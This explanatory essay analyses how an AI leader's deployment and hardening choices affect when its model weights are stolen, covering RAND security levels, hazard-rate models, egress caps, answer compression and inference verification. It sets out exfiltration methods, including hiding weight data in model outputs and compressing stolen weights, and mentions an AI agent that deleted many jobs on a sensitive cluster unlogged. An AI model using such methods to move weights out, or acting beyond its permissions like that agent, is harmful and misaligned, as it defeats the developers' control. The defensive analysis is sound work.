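# How an AI leader's own choices affect how soon its model weights are stolen

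## What model weights are, who might steal them and how well they are guarded

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in a computer file, usually a very large one, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. The companies that train the most capable models expect foreign intelligence services to try to steal that file. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, have been hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter this threat, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

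Suppose a company finishes a model well ahead of its rivals' and expects one of them, probably backed by a state, to steal it eventually. The timing of the theft depends in part on what the company does next. It can put its engineers and its own AI systems to work on security for a few months, which should delay the theft. Or it can sell the model to everyone at once, which brings in money but puts copies of the weights on more machines and gives more people a possible route to them. A company that fears theft may feel it has to hurry and use the model while nobody else has it. If hurrying also brings the theft forward, the company loses some of what it gained, so it needs to know how large each effect is and which is larger.

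The *leader* is the company or country with the most capable AI, and its *lead* is the number of months its rivals need to reach its current level. The *time to theft* runs from when the model is finished until a rival has a usable copy of its weights. Nobody knows in advance when theft will happen, so it is useful to estimate a *hazard rate*, the chance per month that the weights are stolen if they have not been stolen already. *Hardening* is work that makes theft slower, more expensive or less likely. *Wide deployment* means offering a model to many users, usually through many data centres and partner companies. A *limited release* restricts the model to selected users or the company's own staff.

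### What a thief gets

The standard work on protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people at companies that build frontier models (those that match or beat the best of their time). They concentrated on weights because this one file holds the result of everything expensive that goes into a model. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. That money bought thousands of chip-years of computing, and the developers also needed huge datasets and their own in-house improvements.

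A thief skips all of that. He still needs chips to run the model. He also needs its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thinks he might be able to work that out from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). At that price, the $78 million that trained GPT-4 would buy nearly 16 trillion tokens of output. These are old prices for old models, but they show roughly how much less it costs to run a model than to train one. A thief can run the model for himself on a few machines, but he needs a data centre to run thousands of copies.

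A thief also gets the model without most of its restraints. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) covers the security parts of a report Anthropic published that month. At the time, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public but offered Mythos 5 by invitation only, because of its skill at hacking. The two models had identical weights, but Fable 5 had a broader set of classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have had Mythos 5 without any classifiers.

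Moving weights out of the leader's systems without permission is called *exfiltration*. The size of the files makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or stop. Frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024, and RAND expected them to grow. A defender can also set an *egress limit*, a cap on how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights.

*Distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs, differs from weight theft because it doesn't require access to the weight file. The distiller sends the model many questions, through an ordinary or fraudulent account, and trains another model to answer in the same way. The resulting imitation reproduces some of the original's abilities better than others. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that AI companies based in China are doing this to US models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier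 AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). RAND lists distillation among the ways of attacking a model, but guarding the file offers no protection against it, because distillation uses the outputs that the company sells.

*Algorithmic secrets* are the unpublished methods for training better models. They fit in a few pages or in a person's memory. RAND says that a model's architecture, for example, is a much smaller piece of information than its weights, that far more people need to know it to do their jobs, and that an engineer can carry it out of the building in his head. A rival who gets such secrets still needs the chips, the data and months of training. But he can use them in every model he trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give him one model immediately.

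People can gain unauthorized use of a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and got a key that let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models in the world. They could query Mythos Preview for about two weeks but never had access to its weights. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.

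### Who the thieves are, and RAND's five levels

Those who might try to steal a frontier model range from hobbyists to intelligence services, and a defence that stops a hobbyist will hardly slow an intelligence service. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes by the attacker's resources and defined a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. A system reaches a level if it can probably withstand attacks of that class.

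| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who aim at everybody at once |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Operations by crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
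| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies; the top states can run more than 100 of these a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most advanced states, on the rare occasions when they commit a dedicated team to one target |

An *insider* is anyone with authorised access, including employees, contractors and the staff of cloud providers. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

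The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for a leader worried about a rival country, because at SL4 the attackers include states, which operate on a much larger scale. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, that the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China employed more than 175,000 hackers, and that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. States also reuse their tools, so each additional attack costs them much less than the tools' list price suggests.

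Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it and adds more. At SL2 a company keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, records every sensitive interaction and makes staff log in with hardware keys. At SL3 it lets fewer people access the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard. It also needs two independent layers of security, on the assumption that an attacker will get through one. SL4 requires isolated storage, hardware-enforced limits on output, and special equipment for every outside connection. SL5 adds further requirements, and no company reaches it quickly.

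RAND's researchers listed 38 routes to the weights, from unpatched software to bribery to armed break-in, and asked the experts how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. By their scores, eight of the routes are probably infeasible for anyone below the level of a state but feasible for states. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, so the scores are least reliable where a leader would most want them to be reliable. Each score also covers only a single operation. A state that tries ten times has a better chance of success than any one score implies, which is one reason to treat theft as a risk per month instead of assuming that security either holds or fails.

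RAND published the scale in 2024 and said its lists of measures would need correcting over time. Officials, journalists and security reviewers still use it. But its classes describe what attackers could do in 2024, and AI has since changed what a given team can do. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), American officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaking into several US government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and the FBI use, with the help of Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and lets its users target many organisations. If tools like that spread to criminals, a company could keep every measure on the SL3 list and yet lack the protection SL3 is meant to provide.

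### Where the leading companies stand in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies sit at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has looked closely at how the two companies protect themselves, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that SL3 is well below the level needed to hold off a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

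Anthropic disputed this, saying RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

The objection is partly fair, because an outsider can miss controls that a company doesn't disclose. But an outsider can just as easily miss weaknesses, so it isn't obvious which way the lack of access would bias the result. The dispute is also only about whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below it. Anthropic had already addressed theft by states in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. According to the post, the company designed its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states armed with chains of previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for stopping those two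 kinds of attacker.

Anthropic's ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level 3") is easily confused with RAND's SL3, a different standard meant to protect against similar attackers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic introduced ASL-3 with the model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly to keep others from illicitly obtaining the weights. RAND's standard covers insiders, while Anthropic's excludes sophisticated insiders. "Just below" might refer only to that gap, at least in Anthropic's case. The public evidence for OpenAI is thinner and rests on the newspaper's two unnamed sources and on Rosen.

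Anthropic's report lists ten controls on its weights, including egress limits, a rule that two people must approve any access, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Several match RAND's recommendations for SL2 and SL3. Six of the ten have caveats that Anthropic redacted from the public version without indicating which six, so readers can tell that the protections have gaps but not where. Elsewhere, the report describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The AI use of the employee who started the agent was not logged, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Nothing suggests that weights were at risk in that case. Still, Anthropic concedes that its monitoring does not yet cover all employees or all use of such clusters, which would help an insider trying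 to steal weights.

Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder, for three reasons. As it adds computing capacity from more providers, some of them with weaker security than others, attackers have more places to try. AI is also improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. Finally, when a company checks its customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, it closes cheaper ways of getting the model's capabilities, which makes stealing the weights more attractive. A leader that restricts access could therefore lose some of the benefit because attackers try harder to steal the weights.

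A leader's best model may be one that the public has never heard of. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the same report that it had a "Model 2", which it had no plans to release and which its staff were using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Customers can't use a model that is kept inside the company, but its weights still have to sit on machines that staff use every day. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and he objected that Anthropic was still guarding it only to the ASL-3 standard.

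One reason the companies haven't moved up a security level is that doing so would slow them down. Rosen says they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can see, among other things. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow model development. For example, researchers would run fewer experiments on the weights if each one needed a colleague's approval. Rosen also wants the US government to help by providing classified threat assessments and specialists whom the companies lack.

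### What the lack of a known theft can tell us

This evidence concerns exposure to theft, and neither Faisal nor Mehta reports that a state has taken the weights of a frontier model. The losses RAND could point to in 2024 were leaks, one certain and one arguable. They involved a Meta language model that got onto the internet in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

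This offers little comfort, because a theft could go unnoticed. A theft becomes known if the thief leaks the weights onto the internet or demands a ransom, and probably also if a company starts selling a suspiciously similar model. But an intelligence service that wants the model for its own use has every reason to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them.

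The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. If someone put the chance of such a theft at 30 per cent before looking at the news, and only one theft in ten would have become public by now, finding no reports should lower the estimate to about 28 per cent. If eight in ten would have become public, it should fall to about 8 per cent. These inputs are invented, but RAND's interviews suggest that the first case is closer to the truth.

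The intrusions into the CIA's and FBI's networks also leave the question open. They make it hard to believe that a company at SL3 could keep out the same hackers if they seriously tried to get in. But getting into a network is different from copying terabytes out of it unnoticed, and the AsiaOne report doesn't concern any AI company. We have to estimate the hazard rate for theft by a state from what attackers can do and what stands in their way, rather than by dividing the number of past thefts by the number of months.

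## A simple model of the time to theft

If a leader knew its hazard rate, it could calculate how deployment and hardening would change the time to theft. The rates here are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. They illustrate the effects of the two choices and aren't estimates for any real company.

Researchers already use hazard rates to study competition in AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, the hazard is a disaster that threatens all the competing labs. Theft, by contrast, hurts the leader and helps a rival.

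### A constant risk every month

The model starts with a constant hazard rate h. The chance of getting through a short period of Δ months without a theft is about 1 − hΔ. To get through t months, the leader has to get through every short period, so the chances multiply. As the periods get shorter, the product approaches e^(−ht). If h is 0.10 per month, the chance that nobody has stolen the weights is 55 per cent after six months and 30 per cent after a year.

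Integrating e^(−ht) over all future time gives the mean time to theft, 1/h, which is 10 months here. The median is ln 2/h, or 6.9 months, so half of all thefts would happen before then. The mean is longer because in a few cases the thief takes years. Because the hazard is constant, a thief is as likely to succeed next month if the company finished the model a year ago as if it finished yesterday. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, call the hazard rate the standard way of modelling an event that will happen at an unknown time. Their main example is a fishery whose productivity might suddenly drop.

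There is little evidence for the size of h, but one definition gives a starting point. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the security part of the fast-AI-progress scenario *AI 2027*, defines RAND's security levels numerically. A company reaches a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing the weights within two months. If such an attacker kept trying, a company that just met this standard would face a hazard of −ln(0.95)/2, or about 2.6 per cent a month, which adds up to a 26 per cent chance of theft within a year. A company at SL3 meets the standard against criminals but not against states, so its monthly hazard from a determined state should be above 2.6 per cent. The definition doesn't give an upper limit, and the 10 per cent used here is a guess.

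A thief may be able to steal the weights by several routes. If the routes are independent and have hazards h₁, h₂, ..., the chance that no theft occurs in t months is e^(−h₁t) × e^(−h₂t) × ... = e^(−(h₁+h₂+...)t). The hazards add up, so the leader's total hazard can be split into a part that comes from deployment and a part that doesn't.

### When hurrying gains less than it loses

We can write the hazard as h = a + kd, where d is the scale of deployment and k is the hazard added by each unit of it. The constant a is the hazard that remains even if the company offers the model to nobody, since staff still work with the weights and the file still sits on servers. A straight line is reasonable if every extra site or person brings a small risk of its own. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* has a similar formula for how long a group can keep a secret.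 If each of N people has a small chance p of leaking it in a given period, the hazard is 1 − (1 − p)^N. While the total is small, this is close to pN, so tripling the number of people roughly triples the hazard.

Suppose the company gains d^β a month from its model until a theft and nothing afterwards. If β is 1, tripling deployment triples the monthly benefit. If β is 0.5, tripling deployment multiplies the benefit by only 1.73, which could happen if the company served its most valuable customers first. The expected total is the monthly benefit times the mean time to theft:

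d^β / (a + kd)

If d rises by 1 per cent, the numerator grows by about β per cent. The denominator grows by about kd/(a + kd) per cent, where kd/(a + kd) is deployment's share of the hazard. The total therefore falls, and haste becomes self-defeating, once this share exceeds β. The best scale is where the share equals β, at d = βa/(k(1 − β)).

The table shows results for a = 0.06 and k = 0.04. The totals are in units of one month's benefit at d = 1.

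| Scale of deployment (d) | Hazard per month | Deployment's share of the hazard | Mean time to theft, months | Total if β = 0.5 | Total if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 40% | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 50% | 8.3 | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 67% | 5.6 | 9.6 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 87% | 2.2 | 6.9 | 21.7 |

If β is 0.5, tripling deployment from 1 to 3 cuts the mean time to theft from 10 months to 5.6 and the total from 10 to 9.6. The total peaks at a deployment of 1.5. If β is 1, the same tripling raises the total to 16.7, even though it shortens the lead. More deployment always raises the total when β is 1, because deployment's share of the hazard stays below 1 as long as a is above zero.

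So haste can bring the theft forward without being self-defeating. The loss in the first case is only 4 per cent, and a slightly different guess about a or k would turn it into a gain. The total stays within 6 per cent of its maximum anywhere between half and twice the best scale. The company has to overshoot that scale by a lot to do itself serious harm, as at d = 10, where it loses a third.

The best scale rises with a, so a company that faces a high risk whatever it does should use its model more while it can. Polasky and colleagues describe the same effect in earlier research on fisheries and forests. The threat of a collapse, like a higher discount rate, gives the owner less reason to save the resource for later. But if heavy use makes the collapse more likely, the owner also has a reason to hold back, and the net effect can go either way. In the hazard model, this reason for caution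 comes from k.

Safer deployment may not delay theft. At the best scale, the hazard a + kd equals a/(1 − β), which does not depend on k. Suppose the company halves k to 0.02, perhaps by using better-protected data centres. Its best scale doubles to 3, and if it expands that far, the hazard returns to 0.12 and the mean time to theft is still 8.3 months. The total rises from 10.2 to 14.4, so the change is worthwhile, but all of the gain comes from extra use. If the company halves a instead and again operates at its best scale, it gets the same total and the mean time to theft doubles to 16.7 months. Rodriguez Acosta, in *Resource management under endogenous risk of expropriation*, found a related effect among owners of non-renewable resources who fear expropriation, in that slightly better protection of their property made them over-extract even more.

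These totals assume that only a theft can end the lead, but rivals may also catch up through their own work. If they do so at a rate of 0.10 a month, that rate adds to a. Tripling deployment then raises the total from 5 to 6.2, even with β at 0.5. A leader that will soon lose its advantage anyway has less to lose by increasing deployment.

### Why the speed of hardening matters

Hardening takes time, and a thief can succeed before the company finishes. Suppose the hazard is 0.10 for the b months of work and 0.02 afterwards. When the hazard changes over time, the chance of no theft is e raised to minus the hazard accumulated so far. An earlier paper on conspiracies used an equation that held only for a constant hazard, and *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed it.

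The accumulated hazard by the end of the work is 0.10b, so the chance that the thief steals the weights before then is 1 − e^(−0.10b). If he does, hardening makes no difference. Otherwise, the company can expect another 50 months of safety after the work ends. The mean time to theft is therefore 10 + 40e^(−0.10b) months.

| Length of the work | Chance that theft comes first | Median time to theft, months | Mean time to theft, months | Expected months without theft in the first 24 |
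|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | n/a | 6.9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 12 months | 70% | 6.9 | 22 | 10.2 |
| 6 months | 45% | 10.7 | 32 | 12.8 |
| 3 months | 26% | 22.7 | 40 | 15.3 |

The 12-month programme removes four-fifths of the hazard but leaves the median time to theft at 6.9 months, the same as with no hardening, because the company is still working on the programme at that point. This holds for any programme that takes longer than 6.9 months and has no effect until it is finished. Even perfect security would arrive too late in 70 per cent of cases if it took a year to put in place.

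The means look better because companies that escape theft during the hardening work stay safe for a long time afterwards. But a model loses value as newer ones overtake it, so a leader gains little from protecting a four-year-old model. The last column of the table therefore counts only the first two years, and on that measure a year of hardening adds about one month.

A programme that finishes sooner can protect the weights better, even if it reduces the hazard less. If one programme takes six months to bring the hazard down to 0.02 and another takes twelve months to bring it down to 0.01, the chance of reaching month 24 without a theft is 38 per cent with the faster programme and 27 per cent with the slower one. The slower programme only catches up at month 60.

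A company that has to run a long programme can improve its odds by doing the quickest and most useful jobs first. If the hazard falls evenly from 0.10 to 0.02 over a year instead of dropping at the end, the median time to theft is 10.9 months, about the same as for a six-month programme that delivers everything on its last day. The order of work matters because the hardest steps may well be slow. Dean forecast that getting from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months, even as a top government priority.

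The risk of theft during hardening also depends on how widely the company deploys the model in that time. With the rates from the deployment example, there is a 45 per cent chance that the weights are stolen before six months of hardening are complete. Tripling deployment during those months raises the chance to 66 per cent, while keeping the model inside the company lowers it to 30 per cent. Keeping it inside means giving up six months of sales, but the company can deploy widely afterwards at a much lower risk.

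### How much to spend on security

Security also costs money. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the best-known rule for how much to spend. Under certain conditions, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the loss it would expect without the extra spending.

In their model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds against the firm's existing defences, and L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The expected loss is therefore vL. Spending z dollars on security lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and every extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm chooses z to maximise

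(v − S(z, v))L − z

and so it stops when another dollar of spending would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar.

In one example, the expected loss is $400,000 and an attack is certain to succeed without more security. The best choice is to spend $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss, which halves the chance of a breach. The spending and the remaining expected loss then total $300,000. Spending another $100,000 would reduce the expected loss by only $67,000.

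The 37 per cent is easiest to derive for one of the two classes of function Gordon and Loeb studied, S = ve^(−cz), in which each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The best z is then ln(x)/c, where x = cvL is the effectiveness of security, c, multiplied by the expected loss without it, vL. As a share of that loss, the spending is ln(x)/x, which peaks at 1/e, or about 37 per cent, when x = e. The firm should spend little if security is very effective, because a small amount is enough, and also if it is barely effective, because the money achieves little.

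A frontier AI company doesn't meet several of the model's conditions. Gordon and Loeb assume a single threat whose probability the firm can't influence, a firm that cares only about average outcomes, and no large fixed cost before protection starts to work. They say the model isn't meant for catastrophic losses or for protecting national assets, and a government may well see frontier weights as a national asset. The model also covers only one period, so the rule doesn't account for timing. A programme that takes six months and one that takes twelve look equally good if they cost the same and end with the same protection.

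The limit also depends on how quickly the returns to security diminish. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that satisfy all the original assumptions but have an optimal spend close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the optimum came close to 100 per cent. In his examples, a firm can remove the threat almost completely if it spends enough, so spending nearly that much is worthwhile. Ebel and Mitra (2023) report in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* that later work proved the 37 per cent limit holds whenever S is log-convex, which means that no dollar removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Protecting weights can easily break that condition, because a thief with ten ways to get the file out may be barely hindered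 until the last one is closed.

### Attackers who respond

So far, the hazard hasn't depended on how much the attacker wants the weights. Ebel and Mitra let him choose how often to try. Each try costs him c and succeeds with probability s, and success is worth G. He gives up once s falls below 1 − e^(−c/G). They call what the defender must spend to lower s to this threshold the "price of deterrence".

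In their numerical example, a success is worth ten times the cost of a try, and each try has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding before the defender spends anything. As the defender begins to spend, the attacker makes up for his worse odds by trying more often, from 1.9 times to a peak of 3.7. As spending rises further, he cuts back, and he stops completely when it reaches 6.9 units. Gordon and Loeb's formula recommends spending only 1.7 units on the same system, but against this attacker the defender does best by spending about four times as much, enough to deter him completely.

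A company may be unable to deter a state that wants its weights. If a successful theft were worth a thousand times the cost of an attempt, the state would keep trying until each attempt had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of success. The company can still delay the theft.

Attackers also try harder to steal a better model. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, describe a race in which an attacker looks for a flaw and a defender tries to find it first. If the attacker chooses the level of effort that is best for him, his chance of winning is 1 − √(mμ/θ), or zero if that is negative. Here m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, μ is the rate at which it repairs a breach, and θ rises with the value of the target and falls with the cost of attacking. If the defences hold the chance of a breach to 50 per cent and the target then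 doubles in value, the chance rises to 65 per cent with the same defences. A leader that pulls further ahead should therefore expect the value of a to rise.

Majumdar and Chavan were mainly thinking of attacks such as malicious prompts, where the attacker benefits only until the defender repairs the flaw. Fast repair deters these attacks well. It does much less to protect weights, because removing an intruder from the network doesn't take back the copy he has made. The company has to rely almost entirely on m, finding the flaw before the intruder does.

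Hardening security with AI may also prompt attackers to invest more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) analyses a contest in which the attacker gains more from increasing its own investment as the defender invests more in AI, which can shrink the defender's initial advantage. A company that lowers its hazard to 0.02 may therefore be unable to keep it there.

### Shared flaws and sudden jumps

Adding up hazards is correct only if the routes are independent, and often they aren't. If ten data centres each have a hazard of 0.01 and their weaknesses are unrelated, the total is about 0.10. But if they all run the same software, and a thief can get in only through a flaw in it, the total is 0.01 whether the company uses one data centre or ten, and a + kd overstates the danger of adding sites.

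The same dependence makes layered defences weaker. Two independent barriers that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred, which is why RAND wants two independent layers at SL3. If a single flaw opens both, they fail together one time in ten. A company that runs identical software everywhere therefore adds less risk with each new site but also gains less protection from each new barrier.

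The hazard can also jump. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, note that cyberattacks often come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a vulnerability, and that memoryless models don't capture this well. In their model, every attack makes further attacks more likely for a while. With the settings of one simulation, each attack sets off 0.6 more on average, so in the long run there are 2.5 times as many attacks as without this effect.

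Reacting quickly is more valuable when the hazard jumps. Suppose the monthly hazard is 0.05 for eleven months and 0.65 for one, perhaps because attackers have learned of an unfixed flaw. The chance of theft over the year is 70 per cent, the same as with a steady 0.10, but more than half of the accumulated hazard falls in a single month. If the company notices in time and holds that month's hazard to 0.05, for example by taking the weights off its partners' machines, the chance for the year drops to 45 per cent. With a steady hazard, acting in a single month would reduce the chance much less.

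Security also weakens as technology changes, which Callegaro and colleagues include in their model. The hardening example left this out and kept the hazard at 0.02 permanently. If the hazard instead rose by 0.005 a month, it would return to 0.10 sixteen months after the company finished the work.

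## How serving more users makes it quicker to get a copy out

A thief who has broken into the computers that run a model still has to get the weights out, which takes time over a network because the file is so large. The minimum time is the file's size divided by the amount of data he can send out each day. If the file is 10 terabytes (10,000 gigabytes) and the egress limit lets 100 gigabytes leave the data centre each day, he would need 100 days even if he used the whole limit.

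The company can't set the limit on outgoing data below what its customers need. If it gains ten times as many users and raises the limit to 1,000 gigabytes a day, the thief needs only 10 days to copy the weights out.

The longer the thief needs, the more likely the company is to find him first. If it has a 2 per cent chance of noticing him each day, he has a 13 per cent chance of completing a 100-day theft and an 82 per cent chance of completing a 10-day one. Another tenfold rise in traffic would only raise his chance from 82 to 98 per cent. At 10 gigabytes a day, he would need 1,000 days and would almost certainly fail. The hazard from this route therefore stays close to zero while traffic is small compared with the file, then climbs steeply, and levels off once a thief who gets in can nearly always finish. This differs from the simple model, where the term kd makes the hazard rise in a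 straight line with deployment.

In practice the thief couldn't use the whole connection, because customers who received pieces of the weights instead of answers would complain at once. He would have to hide the data in answers that still looked normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before anybody can react, for example because thousands of servers each send out a small piece. A theft that takes days or weeks gives security staff a chance to step in, and one that takes months or years may yield a model that is no longer worth having.

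### Capping the traffic

Ryan Greenblatt argued for strict egress limits in 2024, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. In the most ambitious version, the company lets less data leave over the model's whole working life than the weights contain, so even a thief who controlled every server in the building couldn't send out a full copy.

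This works only if normal traffic is small compared with the file. Greenblatt's core assumption is that, over its lifetime, a company's best model will produce at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights hold. Under a common rule of thumb, a company trains a model on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (each number in its weights). He reasons that if customers wanted vastly more tokens than the model had seen in training, the company would have done better to spend more on training and sell them a better model. Most of the tokens a model processes are also input, which doesn't have to leave the data center.

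He imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens in total. If the company could compress the tokens to 0.1 bits each, they would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

The result depends heavily on his guesses. The same books would be as large as the weights of a 10-terabyte model. In an experiment for the post, his colleague Fabien Roger compressed text from small models to below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, ten times the size of the 10-terabyte model.

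Real traffic in 2024 would have let a thief send out less data per day than in the GPT-6 example. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Greenblatt guessed that a tenth of those came from GPT-4 and assumed its weights were about a terabyte. At six bytes a word, GPT-4's output was 60 gigabytes a day, so a thief using the whole connection would have needed about 17 days. A cap without compression would have slowed the theft but not prevented it within the model's lifetime.

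The assumption also holds less well for cheaper models. Companies build some small models to serve huge numbers of people, and these produce far more text for their size. A leader that sells a smaller model to the public and restricts its best one can therefore keep a much tighter cap on the weights it most wants to protect.

A company can use its model internally without loosening the cap on outbound data. Greenblatt suggests placing the researchers' computers next to the servers that hold the weights, so that most of what the model writes for them never crosses the capped connection. Rejected drafts and intermediate reasoning can stay inside too. The company could then run its best model day and night on its own research with very little outbound traffic, though its staff would have to put up with working inside the restricted network.

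A cap is attractive mainly because it is simple to enforce. Counting the bits that pass through a cable is much easier than making complicated software free of flaws. Several independent devices can do the counting, and the company can choose a cable that physically cannot carry the weights out quickly.

Greenblatt gave about a 25 per cent chance that the scheme could cheaply force attackers to get past the building's physical security. He gave about a 60 per cent chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful defence, even without strong guarantees. He noted that he isn't a security expert. He considered the ratio of output to file size the main uncertainty, and AI companies know that ratio but outsiders mostly don't.

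### Making the answers smaller

A company can serve more users under the same cap if it compresses the answers before sending them. In Greenblatt's scheme, a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate runs on both sides of the capped line and predicts what the stronger model will write. Only the information needed to correct those predictions has to cross the line, so more predictable answers take less data to send.

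Ordinary compression software shrinks most text to about a third of its size, and earlier methods based on language models had shrunk Wikipedia articles to about a tenth. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapting the language model to particular subjects halved the compressed size of real chatbot conversations, compared with using the same model unadapted.

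Answers can be compressed further if their exact wording doesn't have to be kept. Asking the model to restate its answers briefly, then compressing the result, shrank maths and coding answers to between 3 and 4 per cent of their original size. Customers would have to accept terser answers, which may suit someone who wants working code better than someone who wants a story.

The paper's most extreme method sends only ten bits per problem. A small model attempts the problem, asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and then revises it. Sender and receiver can both run the small model, so only the ten answers have to be sent. Of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve, this method corrected 23 to 72 per cent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones.

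Some of that improvement did not come from the large model. On a set of 34 competition maths problems, the small model rescued 11 per cent instead of 7 when it answered its own questions. The method fails too often to replace normal answers, and the proposed fallback is a short rewrite or exact compression.

The more dependable methods are already useful to a leader that wants to grow. If it compresses its answers to a tenth of their size, it can serve ten times as many users under the original cap of 100 gigabytes a day, and a thief still needs 100 days to get a copy out. The leader has to pay for the extra computing, and it gains no security if it raises the cap in proportion to the number of users.

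Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could cut the time needed to send out stolen weights from months to days by compressing them. A company that uses the size of the file on its own disks to set a cap on outgoing data therefore needs a wide safety margin.

### Checking that the answers are genuine

A company can also check its model's answers, so that a thief can use only a small part of the outgoing data. The method that Rinberg and colleagues developed in 2025 relies on how language models choose words. At each step, the model computes how likely every possible next token is, and the software then makes a pseudorandom draw determined by a starting number called a seed. Someone who has the same model, question and seed can repeat the draw and should get the same token.

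The company records each question, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of the questions. If an intruder has altered the answers to carry hidden data, some of the tokens will differ from those the server produces.

Even honest answers don't match perfectly, because computers round numbers and add them in an order that depends on how busy they are. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, two runs occasionally produce different ones. The checker has to tolerate these differences, so a thief can hide data in them. The researchers calculated the most data a thief could send by choosing only tokens the checker would accept. They expect real leaks to be much smaller than this upper limit.

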